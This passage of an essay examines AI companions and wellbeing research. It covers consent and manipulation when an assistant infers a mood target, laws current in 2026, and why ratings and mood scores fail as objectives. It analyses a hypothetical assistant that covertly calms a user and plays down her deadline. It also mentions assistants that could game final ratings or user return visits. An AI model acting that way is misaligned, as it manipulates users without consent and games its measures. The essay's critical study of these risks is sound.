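The same problem affects *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. They scored 0.48 lower than the others on a standardized measure of wellbeing that included life satisfaction, feelings and loneliness. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot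 about themselves. Yet across all users, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing.

Stanford University (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose group ran the study, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't show that chatbots make people lonelier, because someone who has just moved to a new city and knows nobody may be unhappy and also glad of a chatbot to confide in. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. The survey also doesn't neatly separate companion users from everyone else, since 47% of the people who named some other main purpose still described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "companion".

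Evidence from companion users' social media posts is also mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found more expressions of grief and more attention to other people in these posts, but also more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, users described feeling understood and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also relying on the chatbot too much and withdrawing from people. As in Facebook's experiment, the words in posts don't reliably show how people feel, since someone may start writing about loneliness because a companion has helped her admit it.

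### Where chatbots have helped

The strongest result in favor of a chatbot comes from an app for treating mental illness. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave 106 adults four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had trained for therapy, while another 104 waited for access. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptoms fell about 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations more in the Therabot group than in the waiting group.

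That is a large effect, but it is easy to do better than a waiting list, as the music therapy trials showed. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, which doesn't happen when someone confides in an ordinary assistant.

Therabot's result is compatible with Kirk's. Kirk's participants came from the general population, and many had little depression to relieve. The model they used was warm but didn't provide a course of treatment. Therabot's users had also more or less asked for the change, like the people in the trial of LUCID's anxiety software.

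Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking with an AI companion made people less lonely, mainly because they felt heard. According to Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I*, studies have found that this relief is about as great as that from talking with another person. Kirk's trial found no clear effect of warmth on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection after a month. Both findings could be true if a chat helps for an evening and the user is alone again the next day. Someone with nobody else to call may reasonably want that relief, even if they have to chat again to get it back.

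It is less clear whether people become attached or addicted to chatbots in the clinical sense. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof of true attachment or addiction, and Kirk's results don't provide any. Participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, but fans of a long television series might give similar answers after the last episode. To diagnose an addiction, a clinician would look for signs such as someone returning to a chatbot even though it is harming their sleep and work. A trial that schedules a ten-minute conversation every weekday can't detect this, because the participants don't decide how often to talk.

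## Consent when the system infers the target

Suppose Nora uses an assistant for her email and calendar, and lets it read the sleep data from her watch. Over two weeks, her messages get shorter and angrier, and she sleeps less than six hours on 10 of the 14 nights. The assistant infers that she wants to be calmer, so it softens its replies by putting bad news later, adding a reassuring line or two, and suggesting that she leave things until the morning. Nora never said she wanted this. She is staying up to write a complaint, due on Friday, about 60 hours of unpaid overtime.

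Friends can do most of this without permission. A friend who sees that Nora is exhausted can just speak more gently. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* (2026), gives the example of texting a friend to suggest a morning run after the friend has said they want to run more and don't like running alone. The text influences the friend, but they know who is influencing them and why, and the goal was already theirs. Nora doesn't know that her assistant is influencing her, or why, and she didn't give it the goal. The assistant also applies its guess to every reply for weeks, and if it softens the news about her complaint, she may not realize how urgent it is.

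*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) sets a stricter standard. It defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their own mental states, so that nobody can read or alter those states without consent to condition the person in any way. Lavazza was writing about brain implants, and the rule would forbid much ordinary tact if applied strictly to conversation. But the definition is useful because it separates reading a mood from changing it. Nora agreed to share her sleep data, so at most she consented to having her mood read.

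### Five conditions and where they strain

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. A patient validly consents to an operation if the surgeon gives them the information that matters, they understand it, they agree voluntarily, and they have the capacity to decide. Research ethics adds the power to withdraw, which the Nuremberg Code of 1947 gave to people taking part in experiments.

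Nora doesn't know which mood the assistant is aiming for. She would need to know that to decide whether to accept it, along with what evidence the assistant used, how its replies will change and what she might miss as a result. Farina describes three ways consent can be absent or inadequate. The person might have refused if asked, might not know that the system is reading their emotions, or might know that but not what the company does with the results. Nora is probably in the third position. She remembers connecting her watch, but she thought it was for scheduling meetings.

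**Understanding.** Even an honest explanation can go out of date, because the target moves when the model updates. Suppose that Nora had agreed in March to an arousal target of −0.1, on a scale from −1 (very sleepy) to 1 (very activated). Each week, the system takes her latest data as a sign that she wants a little more calm, and lowers the target by 0.03:

target after *n* weeks = −0.1 − 0.03*n*

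After 20 weeks the target is −0.7, which is close to drowsy. Each update was too small for the company to think of telling her. Her agreement in March covered the original target and perhaps the next few, but hardly the current one.

**Voluntariness.** Nobody forces Nora to use the assistant, but if the softening comes bundled with the email and calendar she depends on, refusing it means losing them too. Her position would be worse if her employer supplied the assistant. The employer would save 60 hours' pay if she calmed down and forgot about the complaint, and she might worry about how turning the feature off would look.

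**Capacity.** Farina argues that a system which changes someone's emotions can also change the deliberation behind their decisions. On one view of moral judgment, feelings determine the decision and people use reasons only to justify it afterward, so whoever controls the feelings controls the decision. On a milder view, emotions make a person's values more noticeable to them. Nora's anger, for example, keeps her aware that she ought to be paid for her work. If the assistant calms her first and asks permission later, she may agree partly because her reason for objecting no longer seems important.

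However, exhausted and angry people don't always decide well either. Nora might refuse help at two in the morning that she would welcome after a good night's sleep. But a company that waits until she is in the mood most likely to make her say yes is choosing her answer for her. It would be better for the company to ask before any steering starts, when she is rested.

A user can't withdraw from steering she doesn't know about. If she discovers the softening on Saturday and turns it off, she has still missed Friday's deadline. The effects of steering can also outlast it, as they did for the X users who kept following the accounts the algorithm had shown them.

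### Whether the terms of service are enough

The company might answer that Nora did consent, because she accepted terms that allow it to "personalize responses to improve your experience". Facebook's researchers relied on a similar argument for their emotional contagion experiment.

General consent works in some cases. A patient can agree to an operation without approving each stitch, and someone who buys a ticket to a horror film agrees to be frightened without knowing when. A company can't list in advance every adjustment its assistant will make, and few users would read such a list.

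But the person buying the ticket knows that the film is meant to frighten them. Terms that mention only personalization wouldn't tell Nora the target, because they would cover making her calmer, livelier or more inclined to shop. General consent could be enough if the request named the kind of mood, the data and the limits. For example, the company could ask whether it may use her sleep data to make its replies calmer, and promise not to leave out facts or deadlines. She might well understand that request if it were one sentence on a screen of its own, but she probably wouldn't see it on page 14 of the terms.

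### Thanks afterward

Suppose Nora misses the deadline, finds out what the assistant did, and is glad. She is sleeping better and thinks the fight with her employer wasn't worth it. Her being glad now doesn't necessarily mean the assistant knew what she wanted all along.

John Rawls gave a reason to resist this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined a psychological process that could convert each of two people with different religious or philosophical beliefs to the other's view against their wishes. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterward, but Rawls thought converting them would still be wrong. Their approval counts for little because the process would have produced it whichever way it ran. Nora's gratitude raises the same suspicion, since a calmer person tends to mind less about 60 hours' pay and about what an assistant did without asking.

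Approval isn't always suspect, though. People who reluctantly take up swimming may come to love it because they have learned something about it that they didn't know before. To find out whether Nora's approval is of this kind, the company could tell her exactly what it did and then use Schermer's test, asking her again after a few weeks without the softening.

Companies that ask only current users will also overestimate approval, because people who hated the change may have left. If 200 of 1,000 users leave and 640 of the remaining 800 say they are glad, the company can report 80% approval, even though only 64% of the people it steered have said they approve. Some of those 640 may be like Rawls's converts.

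Even if users reliably approve of a change afterward, they haven't consented to it. If a friend sells Nora's old car for a good price while she is on vacation, she may be delighted, but the friend had no right to sell it. Consent gives a person control over what happens to them only if they give it beforehand. This is compatible with Schermer's view that a change can become a person's own if they identify with it later. Nora might identify with her new calm and still have a complaint about how she got it. Her thanks are more useful as a reason for the company to offer the next user the same change and let that person choose.

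### Whether the softening is manipulation

If the assistant had no permission, it may also have manipulated her. Philosophers and legal scholars agree that manipulation is bad but disagree about why.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) focus on secrecy. As *On manipulation by emotional AI* describes their account, a manipulator uses hidden means to exploit weaknesses in how someone thinks or feels, in order to steer that person's decisions. Nora's case fits fairly well. She doesn't know about the softening, it works better because she is tired, and it affects whether she finishes the complaint. If the assistant told her, "I'm going to keep my replies calmer because you seem tense," the influence would no longer be hidden, so it wouldn't count as manipulation on this account. A sentence in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough, because she still wouldn't know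 about the softening while it was affecting her.

In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), Robert Noggle argues that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should follow good reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. On this account, Nora's anger is fitting because her employer really does owe her the money, so trying to make her feel that it doesn't matter much would be manipulative. It would still be manipulative if the assistant announced it first, just as a relative who openly guilt-trips the family is still manipulating them. But if Nora were panicking over a typo in an email, calming her would bring her feelings closer to what the situation deserves, and Noggle's account wouldn't count that as manipulation even if she never found out.

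Noggle judges manipulators by the ideals they accept. If the designers sincerely believed that nobody should be angry at work, they would be mistaken about Nora but not manipulating her. This standard excuses careless companies rather easily, and it is hard to apply to software that has no opinion about which emotions are suitable.

Cass Sunstein's account, also quoted in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, counts influence on people as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". A softer tone makes waiting feel all right without giving Nora any reason to think that her complaint can wait. Disclosure helps if it leads her to think about whether she wants to be calmer, but a notice she has dismissed 50 times no longer does that. The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply, because a doctor's pleasant manner doesn't appeal to deliberation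 either, and few people would call it manipulation.

Farina draws on a fourth account, by Michael Klenk, in which manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. On Farina's version, manipulation happens when an injustice puts someone in a mental state they wouldn't otherwise have been in, and they have no access to the reasons behind the influence. Iago manipulates Othello by lying to him, but someone can also manipulate people through negligence, by spreading false stories without caring whether they are true. This would cover a company that never checked whether Nora wanted to be calmer. It could also cover a feed with an implicit target, which is hard to classify as manipulation under the other accounts because nobody meant to make anyone angry. The drawback is that people have to agree on what counts as an injustice before they can identify manipulation.

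Hidden influence seems the most useful of these standards for a company, because its staff can check whether they have told users about an influence more easily than whether each user's anger is fitting. But disclosure doesn't establish consent. An assistant could tell Nora that it will calm her down but give her no way to refuse. People also sometimes consent to manipulation, as when someone asks a partner to set the bedroom clock ten minutes fast.

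### What the public thinks

Few surveys have asked people about software that changes moods. *On manipulation by emotional AI* comes close, with a representative survey of 2,068 British adults. One question described a toy for children up to 12 that would read emotion in a child's voice, then adapt its games or try to cheer up a sad child. 38% said they would be comfortable with it, 34% wouldn't, and 28% didn't know. Far more people had specific worries, with 68% concerned about who could get the data, for example to sell the child more toys, and 63% about what the toy might say or advise.

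People disagreed much more about the cheering up than about the company behind it. They were also warier of political uses. Only 19% were comfortable with using deepfakes and automated accounts to promote political and social causes.

The wording of the questions may have affected these figures. To say they were comfortable with the toy, people also had to agree that it sounded like fun and that they wished they had owned one. The questions about worries asked whether people "would have concerns", which is easy to agree with. Since the toy is for children, the answers may not apply to an adult's assistant.

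The researchers also held focus groups with 46 people, and one participant described the problem of inferred targets. She feared that the AI might correct a child in a way that was "right for the AI" but didn't match the parents' values. Another had raised her children for nine years without a toy's advice and didn't want any, so a better consent form would presumably not satisfy her.

### When to ask

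Asking Nora seems like the obvious remedy, but questions have costs. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that an assistant should weigh those costs when deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing. In a simple version, let *p* be the chance that the inferred target is right, *B* the benefit if it is, *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question. If Nora answers correctly, the expected values are

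act without asking: *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

ask first: *p* × *B* − *c*

do nothing: 0

Suppose *B* is 5, *H* is 10 and *c* is 2, which are invented values. If *p* is 0.7, acting is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 1.5, so the assistant should ask. If *p* is 0.9, acting is worth 3.5 and asking is worth 2.5, so it should act without asking.

This calculation is sensible for calendar entries, which Horvitz had in mind, but it makes consent unnecessary once a system guesses well enough. There are reasons to ask besides avoiding mistakes. A friend who is 95% sure Nora would accept a job offer still shouldn't accept it for her. Likewise, if Nora is entitled to choose her own mood, the assistant's accuracy doesn't remove that entitlement. The calculation is more useful for deciding how to ask her than whether to ask.

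Timing also matters. For someone having a panic attack, the penalty for asking about mood settings might be 6 instead of 2. With *p* at 0.7, asking is then worth −2.5, the worst of the three options.

### Ways of getting consent

The most open method is to ask Nora how she would like to feel. This avoids suggesting an answer, but the question is surprisingly hard. Many people would say "better", which gives the assistant no specific mood to aim for, and someone in distress may be unable to answer at all.

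The assistant could instead propose a target and wait for Nora to confirm it. It might say that she has been sleeping badly and ask whether she would like calmer replies for a week. She could answer that she is angry for a good reason and would like help finishing the complaint. A proposal is easier to answer than an open question, but a tired person may say yes just to dismiss it. Mood readers also produce many false alarms, so the assistant would tell some contented people that they seem tense. It can avoid this by leaving out the diagnosis and asking only about its replies: "Would you like me to keep things short and low-key this week?"

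The assistant could always display its target, perhaps as a line at the top of the screen reading "Calmer, because of your sleep data". Nora could then notice a mistake without having to suspect one first. The line would add some clutter and might make her self-conscious. A permanent reminder to be calm might also backfire, as aiming for happiness did in the experiment by Mauss and colleagues.

With a veto, the assistant goes ahead unless the user objects. This causes the fewest interruptions, but it leaves the work of objecting to her, and the people with the least energy to object may be those whose moods the system tries hardest to change. Silence is also weak evidence of agreement. A veto works better alongside a visible target, since she needs to know what she is vetoing. Lavazza proposes similar safeguards for brain implants, which should be able to detect, signal and stop any unauthorized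 change to the brain's functioning.

Nora's permission could expire after a month, or when the target has moved too far, so that the system doesn't rely on outdated consent. The second rule requires the system to compare the current target with the one she last approved. If it compares the target only with last week's, a drift of 0.03 a week will never trigger a question. With a limit of 0.2 from the approved target, it would ask her again after seven weeks. The drawback is that she would face more questions, and her permission might expire during a bad week, when she needs the help and doesn't feel like filling in a form.

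Asking users for consent too often can lead them to agree without reading. *On manipulation by emotional AI* cites a finding by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that online content warnings annoyed people, who increasingly ignored them. If Nora taps "yes" without reading, she gains no control, even though the company has a record of her consent.

For most people, it is probably best if the assistant proposes a target once, at a quiet moment, lets them look it up at any time and easily turn it off, and asks again only after a real change. When it makes the proposal, it should also ask what they would want in a crisis. An assistant that hasn't asked can still be polite and use short sentences with someone who is upset, but it shouldn't play down a deadline to calm them.

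### What the law requires in December 2026

The laws closest to Nora's case cover manipulation, emotion recognition, personal data and companion chatbots. None was written mainly to address inferred moods, so each covers only part of the case.

| Law | In force since | Main rule | Nora's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Only if the harm is serious enough |
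| EU AI Act: work and education | February 2, 2025 | Bans inferring emotions from biometric data, with medical and safety exceptions | Only if her employer uses the system on her, with biometric data |
| EU AI Act: disclosure | August 2, 2026 | People must be told about emotion recognition | Only if it uses biometric data |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 25, 2018 | Needs a legal basis for using personal data | Covers her messages and sleep data |
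| California's companion chatbot law | January 1, 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and a suicide protocol | Only if her assistant counts as a companion |
| China's measures on human-like AI | July 15, 2026 | Bans controlling users' psychology as a goal | Only if it offers sustained emotional interaction |

The EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when they meet two conditions. They must distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they must lead that person to a decision that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, confirms that the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. A reassuring line at the end of an email won't meet this test. If Nora missed her deadline and lost 60 hours' pay, a lawyer could at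 least argue about whether the harm was significant.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. Written messages alone don't count. The pulse Nora's watch records overnight may well be biometric data, but the Act doesn't treat physical states such as tiredness as emotions. So an assistant that used the watch to conclude that she was tired would probably fall outside the rules, while one that concluded she was anxious could fall within them.

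If the rules apply, whoever deploys the system must tell people about it, a duty that began in August 2026 according to the European Commission. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that people must be told by the time they are first exposed to the system. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, adds that notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful, so an employer can't avoid the workplace ban by notifying staff. Outside work and education, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, which brings stricter duties such as risk management and human oversight. For stand-alone systems, an amending law has delayed those duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

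The Act also requires providers of chatbots and virtual assistants to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which Nora already knew. A company could comply with all of these duties without mentioning that it was aiming for calm.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has the fullest legal definition of consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. But companies can often use ordinary personal data without consent, because a contract requires it or because they have a legitimate interest. Health data, which probably includes Nora's sleep data, has stronger protection and usually requires explicit consent.

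Uğuz (2025), in *To Regulate or to Be Regulated?*, points out that emotion data doesn't always count as personal data, or as one of the specially protected kinds, and regards this as a loophole. The gap is real for something like a shop camera that estimates the mood of passing strangers and stores no identities, but smaller for an assistant with a user account, where everything is linked to a named person.

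The bigger limitation is that the regulation governs what companies do with data. Nora could validly consent to the use of her sleep records to adapt replies without anyone having to ask which mood she wanted. The regulation does require companies to specify why they use data, and a strict regulator could decide that "personalization" is too vague a description of making someone calmer, but the company would then only have to disclose the target.

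California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes those used only for tasks such as customer service, so Nora's assistant might not be covered. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

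Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded Values and Procedural Defense"), compares the California law and a similar one in New York with a draft of China's measures. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what relationship to have with it, intervening only over dangers such as suicide and self-harm. That would give Nora the authority to choose her target, but a user can hardly exercise that authority if the company has already chosen and doesn't have to say so.

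China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services cover systems that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude work assistants that don't offer such interaction. The measures ban catering to users so excessively that it causes emotional dependency and damages their real relationships. They also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to keep the conversation going. The companion apps that pressed users to stay after a goodbye would have trouble complying.

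Unlike the other laws, these measures regulate a provider's goals directly. Article 10 forbids providers to make controlling users' psychology a goal of the service, according to a Japanese law firm's translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a column in China's Legal Daily, explains that regulators have to look at the product's design and goals because messages that may each be acceptable can together amount to emotional manipulation. Nora's assistant is an example, since no single reply did anything wrong.

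However, the measures don't define "controlling", so it isn't clear whether two weeks of gentle softening would count. They also rely heavily on reminders. Providers have to prompt users about the time after every two hours of continuous use and, when someone seems dependent, show a notice that the content comes from an AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes an expert's suggested wording, "This is a machine, not a real person". A user could read that every evening without learning what mood the system was steering them toward. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

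The measures give special protection mainly to minors and the elderly. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction Services and How to Achieve It") that age is too crude a way to identify vulnerable people and that regulators should also consider mental state. This would fit the problem of capacity better, since a healthy 40-year-old may decide badly after ten nights of too little sleep. But it would also require companies to monitor everyone's mental state more closely, and Nora's trouble began with an assistant that closely monitored hers.

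None of these laws specifies who should choose the target in ordinary use, but China's measures set one for emergencies. Under Article 13, a provider that notices extreme emotional swings in a user must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. This is easy to defend for someone in danger, who may be unable to fill in preferences. But the article makes no exception for people with good reason to be upset. If Nora were using a companion service and her messages on Thursday night were furious enough, the law would require it to calm her down.

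## Why approval ratings and mood scores fail as objectives

Even if Nora had agreed to calmer replies, her assistant's developers would still need a way to measure how well it was doing. Developers train an assistant by scoring what it does, so the score becomes its objective. The score could be based on her ratings of its replies, her mood afterward, or something closer to how well her life is going. Researchers argued about this choice long before such assistants existed, and one early proposal was to train machines on signs of happiness.

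### Training machines on smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison expected any laws for machines far more intelligent than people to have loopholes, and wanted the machines to love people instead. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard saw that a crude score could go wrong. A machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that would raise the average.

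Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would go wrong anyway. Hibbard (2003) quotes an email in which Yudkowsky predicted that a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine's objective. In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

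In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human face. In an email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) also pointed to his newer design, in which the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like and people would check whether it was right.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the designers wanted. The machine doesn't inspect its own code and return it for correction if it does the wrong thing. Nobody gets a chance to mark molecular faces as wrong while the machine is too weak to make them, and once it can, correction comes too late. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* adds that a rule counting only human smiles and one that also counts molecular smiles can fit the same training pictures. Even a perfect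 smile detector wouldn't help, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile.

Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. An ordinary AI assistant can now tell a drawing of a smile from a person smiling, and could explain why nobody wants a galaxy full of drawings. But a system can correctly identify what its designers meant and still have an objective that rewards something else. Even if a machine could measure happiness perfectly, its designers would still have to decide whether happiness is what makes a life go well.

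The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Each family suggests an objective for an assistant.

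### Marta and her letters

Suppose Marta owes $6,000 on her credit cards and has stopped opening the letters. Every Sunday evening for four weeks, she talks to an assistant about it. A soothing assistant would tell her that lots of people have money troubles and suggest a bath and a film. A practical assistant would get her to open the letters, add up what she owes and, in the third week, call the bank, which would agree to a repayment plan.

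The table shows invented figures for how she would fare with each. She rates every session from 0 to 10, and her average mood for the week is on a scale from −5 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant).

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing: rating | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Practical: rating | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
| Soothing: mood | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
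| Practical: mood | −3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

### Adding up the ratings

The simplest objective is the sum of the ratings from *n* sessions:

total = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

The soothing assistant scores higher on this measure, 34 to 26. Marta's scores are reasonable, because she came to the first session frightened, and the soothing assistant made her feel better while the other made her open an envelope. But on the first Sunday she can't know what the bank will agree to in the third week.

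Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current training has this fault in general. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on what users prefer at the moment and paying too little attention to what happens later. People feel relief and validation immediately, so these show up in ratings. Ratings are much less likely to reveal whether someone is becoming dependent on an assistant or losing patience with friends who have needs of their own.

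Denton and colleagues rely on other people's studies. Their argument that ratings would miss slow harm is stronger than the evidence that such harm is common. In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm chatbot had almost no effect on emotional health. Still, a developer who looks only at ratings couldn't tell whether a chatbot was slowly harming its users or having almost no effect on them.

Robots that adapt to their users can have the same problem. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that a therapy or rehabilitation robot might stick to what a patient finds comfortable, because that keeps the patient engaged, and avoid the harder work the patient needs.

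Measuring over a longer period doesn't help if the measure is still poor. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to counting return visits, which often failed to address harms such as addiction. An assistant trained to bring Marta back every Sunday would have an incentive not to address her debt.

### Adding up the pleasant moments

A hedonist would ignore the ratings and look at how Marta feels all week. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher, measured a pleasure by its intensity and how long it lasts. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turned this into a formula. If *u*(*t*) is how pleasant a person's experience is at time *t*, the total over a period of length *T* is

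total = ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) d*t*

which is the area under a graph of mood. With weekly averages, it is just the sum of the weeks. The formula follows from a few assumptions, such as that a neutral hour adds nothing, that making a moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse, and that every moment counts equally whenever it comes. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, gave that name to the average over a period. The reports are subjective, but the rule for combining them is not. To collect them, researchers can prompt people at random moments of the day to say how they feel.

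Marta's total is 6 with the soothing assistant and 2 with the practical one, so the soothing assistant wins again. But if each assistant's fourth-week mood lasts another four weeks, the soothing total stays at 6 and the practical one rises to 2 + 4 × 4 = 18. The winner depends on when the developer stops counting, which the formula doesn't specify.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), which imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, convinced they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people wouldn't plug in for life, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain sort of person and to be in touch with something real. In a later version, he asks whether anyone would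 wish their children a happy life in which their friends secretly despised them.

Some people might refuse the machine because others depend on them. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) removes that reason by suggesting that we imagine being the last person alive, and most people probably still wouldn't want to plug in. A hedonist can call this reluctance a prejudice, but then has to accept some odd results. For example, if the assistant falsely told Marta that the bank had forgiven her debt, and she never found out, every happy week would count fully toward her wellbeing.

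A longer life can also raise the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a choice between 80 years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels very faint pleasure for as long as one likes. If the human averages 3 on Marta's scale and the oyster 0.01, the oyster matches the human's total after 24,000 years. After that its total is higher, and some hedonists accept that the oyster is then better off.

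Nozick's objection doesn't apply to every comforting illusion. He allowed that a short time on the machine might be fine. If Marta watches a film after a bad Sunday, she can still open her letters on Monday.

### Asking her at the end

A developer could instead wait until the fourth week is over and ask Marta how good the whole month was. Suppose she gives the soothing assistant 4 out of 10, because the letters are still in the drawer, and the practical one 8. The objective is then a single number:

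total = her rating of the whole period, looking back

This ranks the practical assistant higher and gives some weight to the order of events, which a sum of moments leaves out. Nozick observes that most people would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of falling happiness, even if the totals were equal.

However, people don't remember their experiences very accurately. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

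The researchers' explanation is that people judge an episode by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. For most participants, the pain eased during the extra half-minute, from 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. If 8.5 was also the worst pain they felt, the peak and the end average 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as better even though it contained more pain.

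In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was only mildly uncomfortable, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. An assistant trained on final ratings could similarly learn to save its most pleasant conversation for just before the user gives the rating.

In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis describe two selves, one that lives through each moment and one that remembers and judges it afterward. They imagine a music lover who enjoys a long symphony until a scratch on the disk produces a horrible noise near the end. The noise ruins only the memory of the experience, though people say it ruins the experience itself. Kahneman had once treated these later judgments as a flawed measure of objective happiness, but here he and Riis consider them important in their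 own right because people care about the story of their lives. They recommend measuring both how people feel in the moment and how they judge their experiences afterward.

That is sensible advice for a researcher, but an assistant's developer who measures both still has to decide what to do when the two measures conflict, as they do over Marta's four weeks.

### Informed desires and lists of goods

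Marta's final rating depends on what she wants from her life, so perhaps the assistant should aim at that directly. *Life satisfaction theories* argues that measuring wellbeing by people's satisfaction with their lives is really a kind of desire theory, in which the desires are about one's life as a whole. Many desire theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the facts. With a weight for each desire, the objective is

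total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

where *w* is how strongly the informed Marta would want something and *s* is 1 if she gets it and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose that she would give 5 to having her debts under control, 3 to being honest with her sister about them and 2 to relaxed evenings. The practical assistant gets her the first two and scores 8, while the soothing one gets her only the evenings and scores 2.

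This handles the experience machine well, because someone in a tank who wants to write a novel hasn't written one. But it is much harder to use, because Marta can say what she wants now but not what she would want if she knew all the facts. The assistant would have to guess, and a company could easily guess that an informed user would want more of its product. Nozick had a deeper objection. He thought that contact with reality matters whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it matters.

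With an objective list of goods, we don't have to guess what a person desires. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list has positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The formula has the same form as before, but *w* is now the importance of each good and *s* is how much of it the person has. If we score Marta from 0 to 3 on enjoyment, friendship, knowledge and accomplishment, with equal weights, she gets 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3 with the soothing assistant and 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 with the practical one.

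The usual objection is that someone else chose the goods on the list. If enjoyment counts more than seven times as much as each of the other goods, the soothing assistant comes out ahead, and Marta may feel strongly that it should. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory could settle such comparisons, because they depend so much on context. Denton and colleagues also warn of paternalism, because standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures.

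### An assistant that changes what she wants

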